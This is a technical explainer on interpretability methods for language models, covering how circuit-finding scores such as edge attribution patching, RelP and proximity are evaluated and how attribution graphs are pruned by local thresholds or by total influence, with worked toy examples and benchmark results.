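Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark for methods that look for circuits, which are subgraphs said to carry out a given behaviour. Each method selects circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and all other edges take their values from a contrast prompt. The benchmark then measures faithfulness, which is the fraction of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

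faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, and "empty" means that every edge has its contrast value. The final score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues added RelP to the results for Llama 3.1:

| Edge score | Names | Arithmetic | Simple multiple choice | Easy science | Hard science | Average |
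|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Proximity | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Proximity did far worse than the scores that use a contrast prompt. In three of the benchmark's 11 combinations of model and task, it did worse than random selection. But an edge can supply much of a node's content on both prompts, and its proximity is then high even though replacing its value changes nothing. The benchmark therefore shows that proximity is a poor way to find what distinguishes two prompts, but it doesn't test how well proximity measures an edge's share of a node.

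Mueller and colleagues also expected contrast scores to have an advantage, because these scores resemble the evaluation. On Llama, edge attribution patching averaged 0.15 when it compared each activation with its mean over many prompts, and 0.08 when it used a contrast prompt instead.

RelP's advantage over the plain gradient is clearer when we compare both with actual patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this for whole components, not edges, using 100 prompts in which the model must pick the right name. The table gives the correlation of each score with the true patching effect:

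| Model | MLPs, gradient | MLPs, RelP | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP fixes most of the gradient's errors for MLPs in the GPT-2 models. For attention, it is much more accurate than the gradient in GPT-2 large but slightly less accurate in GPT-2 small. In Qwen2 7B, the largest of the eight models tested, neither score matches patching closely.

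Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, found a similar advantage when they traced 60 language model errors to the input tokens. They scored each token by its effect on the logit difference between the wrong token and a correct alternative, which requires a contrast token but no contrast prompt. They then masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model stopped making the error. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with CP-LRP, both relevance-propagation methods, and 3.7 with the gradient.

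In one case, a model used a comma after being told not to. The gradient pointed mostly to "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which described the text to be written, while both relevance methods pointed to the instruction about commas. Tan and colleagues also build graphs with signed edges and prune them by absolute value, which keeps strong opposing edges.

A score that matches patching more closely doesn't necessarily give a better subgraph. On the names task with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Mueller and colleagues measured the exact patching effect of every edge and got a worse benchmark score, 0.49 compared with 0.02 for a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Patching one edge at a time may also poorly predict what happens when thousands of edges change together. Every score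 in this section has that limitation, because each rates edges one by one.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition using the same benchmark, found that two strategies worked particularly well: combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

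## Information flow routes: tracing back from a prediction

Once every edge has a score, one simple way to prune the graph is to start at the prediction and work backwards, keeping only the edges that matter most to each node we reach. Ferrando and Voita do this and call the remaining subgraph the prediction's information flow routes.

### The algorithm

Each edge's score is its proximity share. The user chooses a threshold τ, and the algorithm runs as follows:

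1. Start with a single node, the last token's residual stream at the top of the model.
2. Score every edge into that node.
3. Keep the edges that score above τ, together with the nodes they come from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the nodes just added, until there are no new ones.

The scores depend only on vectors that the model computes anyway, so one forward pass is enough. Ferrando and Voita estimate that this makes the method about 100 times faster than a search based on patching.

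We can try it on the four-node graph from the section on Neumann series. The output o takes 0.6 from g, 0.3 from f and 0.1 from e. Feature g takes 0.6 from f and 0.4 from e, and f takes everything from e. With τ = 0.35, the first round keeps only g → o, the second keeps f → g and e → g, and the third keeps e → f. Four of the six edges remain, leaving two of the four paths, e → g → o and e → f → g → o.

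No value of τ suits every prompt, because the same threshold gives wider routes for some predictions than for others. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive viewer in which users can change the threshold and watch the graph of routes become denser or sparser.

### Inside one layer

Several heads can connect the same two tokens, so Ferrando and Voita first score a separate sub-edge for each head and source token, plus one for the residual connection. In their experiments, they drop the sub-edges below τ, rescale the rest to sum to one again, and then add up the shares from each source token to score its attention edge. The residual connection counts towards the edge from the token's own position.

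Suppose a model has two heads and we are at the second of two tokens, with τ = 0.03:

| Sub-edge | Share | After dropping and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Head 1, from token 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Head 2, from token 2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Head 1, from token 2 | 0.02 | dropped |
| Head 2, from token 1 | 0.02 | dropped |

The edge from token 1 then has an importance of 0.31, and the edge from the token's own position has 0.69. Adding the shares first would have given 0.32 and 0.68. Ferrando and Voita also noticed no significant difference between the two orders, but the order would matter if, for example, 12 heads each carried a share of 0.02 from the same token. The whole edge would have a share of 0.24, but dropping sub-edges first would remove it completely.

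The node after an MLP has only two incoming edges, one for the old stream and one for the MLP's output. This has an odd consequence for the proximity score. The distance between the MLP's output and the new stream is just the length of the old stream, so the MLP's proximity is

max(‖new stream‖₁ − ‖old stream‖₁, 0)

An MLP therefore gets a share only if it increases the stream's L1 length. If it adds (−2, 1) to a stream of (4, 1), the result is (2, 2), and the L1 length falls from 5 to 4. The MLP has halved one entry and doubled the other, but its edge scores zero and is left out of the routes. MLP edges usually score well in practice, so this can't be typical. The scoring rule could still miss MLPs that mostly erase information, as many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 seem to do.

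The routes also don't show which part of an MLP produced its contribution. The viewer by Tufanov and colleagues adds this afterwards by listing the neurons that contributed most to an MLP the user selects.

### Heads for indirect object identification

Ferrando and Voita tested the routes on two tasks for which other researchers had already used patching to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The first is indirect object identification, the task with "Mary" and "John" from the previous section.

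In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced that circuit back from the logits with path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections unchanged. Their contrast prompts replace the names with three unrelated ones, so no name occurs twice. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, either directly or with the help of heads that copy each token to the next position. S-Inhibition Heads use this information to turn the attention of the Name Mover Heads away from "John", and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Other heads write against the correct name, and backup heads take over when the Name Mover Heads are disabled.

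Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for many such prompts with τ = 0.03. They counted a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its sub-edges was in the routes, and compared how often each head was active. Most of the frequently active heads belonged to the known circuit, but several heads outside it were active on nearly every prompt. When they subtracted each head's frequency on the contrast prompts, these generic heads disappeared. They conclude that patching finds only what separates the two kinds of prompt, whereas the routes contain everything that contributed, including parts the model uses for almost any text. The routes looked similar in OPT-125m, a Meta model with the same number of layers and heads.

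This is encouraging, but the comparison is shown only as a plot, so we can't say exactly how many of the 26 heads the routes found. On the same task, *CircuitKIT* (2026) found that three versions of edge attribution patching recovered 60 to 67% of the known heads, while ACDC, an older method that tests edges by patching them, recovered 13%. All three versions still had a perfect score on a patching test of the circuit's behaviour, so the share of published heads a method finds doesn't prove whether its circuit is right or wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier research that also concluded that overlap between circuits is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. It warns, however, that faithfulness scores change with small details of the ablation method.

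Recovering the heads is also easier than recovering the mechanism. The S-Inhibition Heads matter because they change the Name Mover Heads' queries, and therefore where those heads attend. The graph has no edge for this effect because attention is frozen. An S-Inhibition Head can still appear in the routes if the vector it writes into the last position's stream is large enough to pass the threshold. But the routes would show it as contributing content directly to the prediction, when its main effect is on where the Name Mover Heads attend.

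### Greater-than and the choice of contrast prompt

In the second task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue it with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found that seven attention heads bring the start year to the last position, where the MLPs in the last four layers raise the probability of later years. They measured performance as the total probability of correct years minus that of incorrect ones. The full model scores 81.7%, and it scores 72.7% when only the circuit receives the original prompt and the rest of the model receives a contrast prompt.

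In that contrast prompt, the start year is changed to one ending in "01". A component that favours years after 32 will then favour years after 01, which include many wrong answers, so patching it damages the prediction.

The heads in this circuit were among the most important in the routes too, again alongside many others. Ferrando and Voita also extracted routes for the contrast prompts. The same heads were about as active with "01" as before, but with "00" the heads specific to the task became less important. Ferrando and Voita say the result for "01" contradicts the original work but is expected, since a model given "01" still has to rule out "00". They take the difference between "01" and "00" as evidence that patching is fragile, because its results depend on a template that a person has to choose.

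But the two findings about "01" are compatible. A head that copies the start year should be equally active whether the year is 1701 or 1732. The content it copies changes, and patching detects that change. The same applies to the heads in the names task that copy each token to the next position. Ferrando and Voita find them active on both kinds of prompt and conclude that they aren't specific to the task. Wang and colleagues include two such heads in their circuit because replacing what they pass on harms the prediction. Comparing how often a head is active on each kind of prompt can't reveal differences in the information it passes on about the names.

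The "00" prompt has its own problem with tokenization. Hanna and colleagues excluded years ending in 00 because GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "1700" as a single token, while it splits "1732" into "17" and "32". A normal prompt with 1700 therefore has no separate token for the last two digits, which the circuit's heads read. Forcing the split into "17" and "00" would give the model a sequence that never occurs in ordinary text. The need to compare numbers hardly changes between the "01" and "00" prompts, since only 00 and 01 are wrong after "01" and only 00 is wrong after "00". The lower activity of these heads may therefore have more to do with tokenization than with the comparison.

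### What patching measures

Activation patching does depend on the choice of contrast prompt, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend contrast prompts because they let the researcher choose which property to trace. If we patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", we find components that handle the person's identity, but not components that register that the answer is a country, because both prompts need those equally. In the names task, changing the last name from "John" to "Mary" lets us trace which name is the right answer, and changing it to "Alice" lets us trace whether a name is repeated at all. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several contrast prompts and keeping track of what each one varies.

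Patching also measures how the output changes when an activation changes, which the routes don't. Copying activations from the contrast prompt into the original run shows whether the model needs the original ones. Copying the original activations into the contrast run shows whether they are enough to restore the answer. Proximity only describes the sum at a node on one prompt, so a high score doesn't establish either.

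Self-repair, where later components compensate for a damaged one, gives Ferrando and Voita a stronger argument. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. An ablation test could easily make the Name Mover Heads look unimportant. Information flow routes avoid this problem because they are computed from the original run, without changing anything. Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the compensation is usually incomplete. They cite a study in which backups replaced about 70% of a component's effect, leaving enough for patching to detect.

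Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that if two components are each enough to produce an answer, changing either one alone has no effect, so a researcher may miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest copying activations from the original prompt into the contrast run in such cases, because restoring either component then brings the answer back. This helps if the researcher already suspects that one component backs up the other. I think information flow routes are the more direct way to find which components supplied the answer on a particular run, and patching is the more direct way to find what would change it.

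### A fixed budget of edges

With a threshold, the size of the subgraph depends on the prompt. That is inconvenient if we want to know how well subgraphs of a given size reproduce the model. Kervadec and colleagues therefore fix the number of edges, s, and call the result the s-Trace. Ideally it would be the subgraph with s edges whose predicted probabilities are closest to those of the full model. Finding that subgraph among millions of edges is infeasible, so they approximate it with a greedy best-first search:

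1. Start with the last token's final representation and put all its incoming edges on a waiting list.
2. Move the highest-scoring edge from the list to the trace.
3. If the node where that edge starts is new, add the node's incoming edges to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the trace has s edges.

Kervadec and colleagues score each edge by its L1 share instead of its proximity, and they keep edges from different heads separate. They didn't use patching because ordinary text has no natural contrast prompt and patching millions of edges in models with up to 14 billion parameters would take too long.

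On the four-node graph, the search adds the edges in this order:

| Step | Edge | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g → o | 0.6 |
| 2 | f → g | 0.6 |
| 3 | e → f | 1.0 |
| 4 | e → g | 0.4 |
| 5 | f → o | 0.3 |
| 6 | e → o | 0.1 |

The search adds the strongest edge third, because that edge only becomes available once the search has reached f. With a budget of two edges, the trace doesn't reach the input, and with a budget of four, it gives the same subgraph as the earlier threshold of 0.35.

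If both methods use the same scores and the same edges, every thresholded subgraph is also a stage of the search. At the first point in the search where every edge on the waiting list scores τ or less, all the edges in the trace score above τ, and no other edge above τ leads into any of its nodes. The threshold algorithm stops under exactly this condition. A budget also gives subgraphs of sizes in between, such as the trace with two edges.

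Mueller and colleagues had to grow their circuits in much the same way when they included information flow routes in their benchmark. For most other methods, they could take the highest-scoring edges in the whole model. That doesn't work when the scores of the edges into each node sum to one, because an edge that supplies half of a node's input scores 0.5 however little the node matters.

The search avoids disconnected edges but still compares shares from different nodes. In a model with 32 heads and a prompt of 100 tokens, the last position's node after an attention block has 3,201 incoming edges, with an average share of 0.0003. The node after an MLP has two, with an average share of 0.5. The search takes an MLP edge with a share of 0.2 before an attention edge with a share of 0.1, even though the MLP edge has the smaller of the two shares at its node and the attention edge has more than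 300 times the average at its own. The search therefore tends to favour MLPs and residual connections over attention.

### What a local threshold keeps and loses

Both methods score an edge by its share of the next node, regardless of how much that node contributes to the prediction. In the four-node graph, a threshold of 0.35 drops the weak edge f → o, and with it the path e → f → o, which has a weight of 0.3 because its other edge is very strong. The same threshold keeps e → g → o, which has a weight of only 0.24, because both of its edges are moderately strong.

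The mismatch gets worse on longer paths. Six edges that each have an importance of 0.03 all count as important at about that threshold, but the product of their shares is

0.03⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

so the path carries less than a billionth of the prediction. Many such paths together could still add up to something. The shares at a node sum to one, so at most 33 of its incoming edges can exceed 0.03, and six steps allow at most 33⁶, or about 1.3 billion, of these paths. But a kept edge in a drawing of the routes gives no hint of whether it belongs to a major path or to one of these.

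The opposite error occurs at nodes with many small inputs. In GPT-2 small, with a prompt of 20 tokens, the last position's node is the sum of 241 vectors. Suppose the residual connection has a share of 0.4 and the other 240 vectors divide the remaining 0.6 equally. Each then has a share of 0.0025, so a threshold of 0.03 removes them all. The node loses 60% of its input, and after rescaling, the residual connection has a share of 1, as if attention had contributed nothing.

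The same threshold is also stricter on longer prompts and in models with more heads, because the node is then divided among more vectors. In GPT-2 small, the node at the 100th token is divided among 1,201 vectors. Ferrando and Voita used thresholds of 0.03 and 0.04 for GPT-2 small but 0.01 for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 heads per layer.

Small losses also accumulate across layers. If the kept edges cover 90% of the input at every node, a random walk backwards through the 24 blocks of GPT-2 small stays on kept edges with a probability of 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. The routes would therefore leave out about 92% of the total path weight.

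One remedy is to multiply each edge's share by its target's influence on the output. In the four-node graph, f → o stays at 0.3 because o is the output. The edge e → g falls to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so it now ranks below f → o.

### Local importance and the output

Even with this correction, we learn only where the content of the final sum came from, not whether the prediction depends on it. A large contribution may point in a direction that no later component reads. Mueller gives a broader reason for caution, using an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking, but who would also have survived if there had been no boulder. The last step in a chain therefore may not depend on the first, even when each step depends on the one before. Mueller argues that such chains are common in neural networks, because an early component can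 usually affect a later one by many routes besides the one we are tracing.

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, described in the previous section, tests effects on the output. On the names task in GPT-2 small, circuits built from proximity scores had an average error of 0.42, compared with 0.03 for edge attribution patching and 0.75 for random circuits. The benchmark's graph connects whole components and ignores token positions, so it differs slightly from the one Ferrando and Voita use.

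The routes did better in a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to perform the task with a known circuit. This let them measure how well each method's scores separate the circuit's edges from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Proximity scored 0.71, so it does pick up some of the circuit's structure. One version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients also scored 0.71, the best method scored 0.81, and patching every edge exactly scored only 0.28.

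Edges that have little direct effect on the output can also be worth keeping. Mueller re-examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. One feature in the circuit promotes the next number in a sequence, but it had no incoming edges because no earlier feature affected the output enough to be included. When Mueller traced back from that feature instead of from the output, the result was a sensible chain in which features for particular numbers led to features for lists of numbers, which led to features for increasing sequences. However, the graph was larger and included some doubtful features, such as ones that respond to numbers inside citations. Mueller suspects that these reflect the texts used in the analysis and have little to do with how the model counts.

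## Pruning attribution graphs by total influence on the output

To avoid the problems of a local threshold, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes and edges by their total influence on the output. Their graphs consist of features, so we first explain where the features come from.

### Transcoders

Single MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. Neurons likely do this because models have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, the open-source library that implements the method. The transcoders described earlier instead use a much larger set of features, which they learn by predicting each MLP's output from its input.

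The first step computes how active each feature is:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x)

Here x is the residual stream, W_enc is the encoder matrix, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each feature also has an output vector in the decoder matrix. The predicted MLP output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activity. Training minimises the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. A cross-layer feature has a separate output vector for each MLP it writes to, so the prediction for one MLP sums the contributions of features from its own layer and all earlier layers.

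Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and 21.7%.

These errors build up when transcoders replace all the MLPs at once, because each layer then reads a slightly wrong residual stream. With its MLPs replaced, the research model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases.

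### Error nodes and edges

A model that agrees with the original half the time isn't good enough to explain a particular prediction. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore run the original model, record each transcoder's error at each position, and add it back as a constant. If one entry of an MLP's output is 5 and the features supply 4.2, an error node supplies the remaining 0.8. With attention and normalisation frozen as well, the resulting model's output exactly matches the original's. It would match however bad the transcoder was, so the match is no evidence that the features describe the computation correctly.

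The nodes of the attribution graph are the active features at each position, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. By default, circuit-tracer includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(t, s) = a_s · Σ_l (d_s,l)ᵀ · J_l · e_t

where a_s is the activity of s, d_s,l is its output vector for layer l, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. J_l is the frozen linear map between layer l and the target.

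One of the prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote each word's first letter in its position in the acronym. Those lead to a feature that promotes "DAG".

Computing the whole graph takes one backward pass per active feature, and the number of active features grows with prompt length. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and compute incoming edges only for the nodes that look most influential so far. They treat unexplored nodes as error nodes and stop after exploring a set number of nodes.

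### Pruning nodes, then edges

With the default settings, the pruning works as follows:

1. Convert the absolute edge weights into shares of each node's input.
2. Compute each node's influence on the output over all paths.
3. Sort the nodes by influence and keep them from the top down, as long as the running total is no more than 80% of the sum.
4. Rescale the remaining shares so that they again add up to one at each node, and recompute the influences.
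5. Score each edge by its share times the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges until they reach 98% of the sum.

In the four-node graph we have been using, e, f and g have influences of 1.0, 0.66 and 0.6, which add up to 2.26. Node e accounts for 44% of the sum, and e and f together for 73%. Adding g would bring the total to 100%, so an 80% cut drops g. (The output has no influence on itself, so an implementation has to keep it separately.)

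The output's remaining inputs are 0.1 from e and 0.3 from f, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75. The influence of f is now 0.75, which gives these edge scores:

| Edge | Share | Influence of target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e → f | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| f → o | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| e → o | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The first two edges reach only 86% of the total, so the 98% cut keeps all three.

An edge's score is the probability that a random walk back from the output uses that edge. Scoring edges this way corrects the error we saw with information flow routes. On the original graph, the local threshold of 0.35 kept four edges, and the paths made up of those edges had a total weight of 0.6. If we skip the node step and instead keep the four edges with the highest influence scores (e → f, g → o, f → g and f → o), their paths have a total weight of 0.66.

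### What the 80% refers to

The 80% is a share of summed node influence, which counts long paths several times, not a share of the output explained. In our example, dropping g removed 27% of the summed influence, but the two paths through g, one of which was the heaviest in the graph, carried 60% of the weight. Rescaling hides this loss because it makes the shares add up to one again. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds correspond only "very roughly speaking" to the share of influence kept, and that they chose the thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable.

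In a real graph, keeping or dropping one borderline node matters much less. The default settings typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Dropping nodes accounts for much of the reduction in edges. A tenth of the nodes form only about a hundredth of the pairs, so if edges were spread evenly, dropping nodes would reduce the number of edges by a factor of 100, and pruning edges directly would reduce it by another factor of five. The remaining graph is still large, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

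### Completeness and replacement

To measure how much explanation is lost by pruning, we need scores that count a dropped node as unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues use two such scores, and both compare the nodes in the graph to error nodes.

To compute the completeness score, we take the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, then average these shares over all nodes with inputs, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of weight, over whole paths to the output, that starts at a token embedding rather than an error node. This is the probability that a random walk back from the output ends at a token.

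When scoring a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the dropped nodes as errors. In our example, g keeps its edge to the output but loses its inputs, and the influence of f falls to 0.3. The output gets 0.4 of its input from e and f, and f gets all of its input from e. Completeness is therefore

(1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.0) / (1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.54

and replacement is 0.4. The so-called 80% cut scores well below 0.8 on both.

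For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give the results of four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 55 costs 0.17 of completeness, while going from 55 to 27 costs another 0.12.

The completeness and replacement scores can differ a lot. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", completeness is almost the same with a cross-layer transcoder (0.80) as with per-layer ones (0.78), but the replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37, since error nodes supply the 39% and 63% of the influence mentioned earlier. Longer paths in the per-layer graph would explain its lower replacement score. If each step backwards avoids error nodes with probability c, the completeness score, then a path of k steps reaches a token with probability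 c^k. The cross-layer scores fit paths of 2.2 steps and the per-layer scores fit paths of 4.0, close to the average lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 edges that Ameisen and colleagues found on a different prompt.

Completeness also rises slowly once a graph contains the most influential features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. A published graph with 21 hand-selected features had a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Their automatic method selected 458 features and reached 0.83 and 0.53. Using 22 times as many features raised the replacement score more than completeness, as expected if the additional features mostly fill gaps in longer paths.

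### Tests of influence

Neither score measures whether the model would behave differently without the highly ranked features. The ablation tests discussed with the Neumann series check this directly, and influence predicted their results better than direct edges did.

The design of these ablations limits what they can show. A cross-layer feature writes to several MLP outputs, and in the original model what it writes at layer 3 may result from what it writes at layer 2, so changing both during a normal forward pass could count the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the changed MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed over a range of layers, so that the change can spread only after that range. They also keep the attention patterns from the original run. As they point out, the direct effect of one feature on another is then almost bound to match the graph, so the ablations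 mainly test whether the indirect effects match too.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the whole graph by making the same small change to the original model and to its frozen replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models' internal states had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grew considerably over further layers. The direction of the change became less accurate gradually, but its size could be completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. They suspect that this happens because normalisation is frozen in the replacement, whereas in the original model it adjusts to the change. A claim that one feature affects another many layers later is therefore less reliable than a claim about neighbouring layers, even if both edges survive the pruning.

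Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer instead. Their method groups features by concept, based on which tokens they respond to in a few related prompts. They then suppressed the groups for one city, state and capital and amplified those for another, without freezing attention. Over 2,450 pairs of US states, the answer changed to the intended capital in 72.8% of cases. Features chosen by their influence in the graph, with the same total influence as the concept groups, worked in 4.2% of cases, and random features worked in 0.7%. In a smaller test with Dallas as the target, the concept groups succeeded in 40 of 49 cases, while features chosen by influence succeeded in at most 6, even with up to 2.9 times as much total influence.

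I don't think this contradicts the ablation results. Removing a feature that promotes capitals in general changes the output a lot, but amplifying it won't switch the output from one capital to another. A feature with high influence contributes to the prediction, but it may not determine which of several similar answers the model gives.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* shows the opposite case, where features with little influence determine the answer. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". In Qwen-3 models, features for the planned word carried a small share of the total influence, probably because most of it went through features that promote "a" and "an" alike. Yet ablating the planning features made the models less likely to output "an" on prompts they had got right. Pruning by total influence could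 remove features like these while keeping the ones that promote both articles.

### Other ways to make the cut

Many researchers have adopted the procedure with minor changes. The example code for circuit-tracer keeps 80% of node influence but lowers the edge threshold from 98% to 95%. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) use the same thresholds.

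In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning and pruned it to about 80% of influence. They then trained a classifier to detect wrong steps from properties of the pruned graph, such as the number of features left, their influence and how densely they were connected. On arithmetic problems, the classifier gave a wrong step a higher error score than a correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method that used only outputs or internal activations. On school maths questions, the figures were 70% and 63%. A pruned graph evidently keeps some information about whether the reasoning was sound, although the signs of an error differed from one kind of task to another.

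A drawback of a cumulative threshold is that the number of nodes it keeps depends on how many weak ones there are. Suppose ten features have an influence of 0.5 each and 1,000 features have 0.01 each. The total is 15, so reaching 80% of it takes all ten strong features and 700 of the weak ones. A fixed cutoff of 0.05 would keep only the ten strong features but discard two thirds of the total influence.

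*ADAG* (2026) uses a fixed cutoff of this kind for graphs of MLP neurons, keeping neurons whose attribution exceeds a chosen fraction of the target's value. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed cutoff to remove edges with weights close to zero and leaves the final selection to human experts. Removing edges by weight is simpler than ranking by influence, but like other local thresholds, it keeps a large edge even if the edge's target has no effect on the output.

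Liu and colleagues prune the edges into each target node separately. They rank all the nodes that can reach the target by their total influence on it, keep the top ones until the running total reaches the threshold, and discard the edges to the target from the rest. In the four-node graph with a threshold of 70%, the output would keep its edge from e, which has a share of only 0.1, and lose its edge from g, which has a share of 0.6. Node e ranks above g because all paths start at e.

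Mazur and colleagues adapted the method to image generators. They ranked nodes separately in the image-processing and prompt-processing streams and kept all error nodes. They defined the 80% cut as the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80%, which would have kept g in our example. Their pruning removed much less, leaving about 42% of the nodes and 10% of the edges.

One reason may be that Mazur and colleagues had already reduced the graph before pruning it. A typical graph for an image feature had about 10,000 nodes, mostly the same features at different positions in the image. They merged each feature's copies into one node by adding their contributions, which left 900 to 1,000 nodes. Merging preserves the total contribution, but it can hide positive and negative contributions from different positions that cancel out.

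Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, go further for long conversations. They average the model's activations over a whole turn (one message by the user or the assistant) and learn features of the average. A 351-token answer then has about 128 feature nodes per layer instead of as many as 45,000. The features describe the answer as a whole, such as its topic or tone, so a graph of them can't show which word affected the output.

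### Keeping the signs

Taking absolute values makes the shares easy to interpret, but it treats suppression as a contribution. Suppose an output receives 3 from feature p, 1 from feature r and −2 from feature q, and q gets all of its input from p. The output is 2. Without p, it would lose both the 3 and the −2, so the net contribution of p is 1, the same as that of r. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to absolute values, and we can compare both with a signed sum:

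| Treatment of signs | Credit to p | Credit to r |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Negative weights set to zero | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Signed sum | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The signed sum gives the right net contributions, but a node whose positive and negative paths cancel would score zero and be pruned, even if those paths had large effects. Taking absolute values of the weights keeps the node. Setting negative weights to zero removes q, so the graph would not show that anything held the output back.

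*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) keeps the signs when it assigns credit to input tokens. It sums the credit reaching each token and divides by the total positive credit, so a token that pushed the target down gets a negative score. Tan and colleagues prune their signed graphs with either a single threshold for the whole graph or a cumulative cut for each pair of layers. The cumulative cut prevents layers with large values from crowding out the others. Either method can disconnect parts of the graph from the target, so they then delete those parts.

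### How much depends on the thresholds

The same graph can produce quite different circuits depending on the thresholds chosen. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned each graph with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. For short factual prompts, two of the resulting circuits shared on average 33% of their combined edges in Gemma 2 2B and 35% in Llama 3.2 1B. Part of this disagreement is deliberate, because Parekh paired strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa.

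Parekh therefore keeps only the edges that appear in all nine circuits. This consensus is about 40 times smaller than the nine circuits combined, but its edges account for 81% of the graph's total absolute edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. To test whether the consensus nodes matter, Parekh copied their activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the consensus nodes, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, and 34.2 for all the nodes in the combined circuits. Other nodes with similar influence produced a shift of only 1.6, which again suggests that influence alone poorly predicts which nodes can change the answer.

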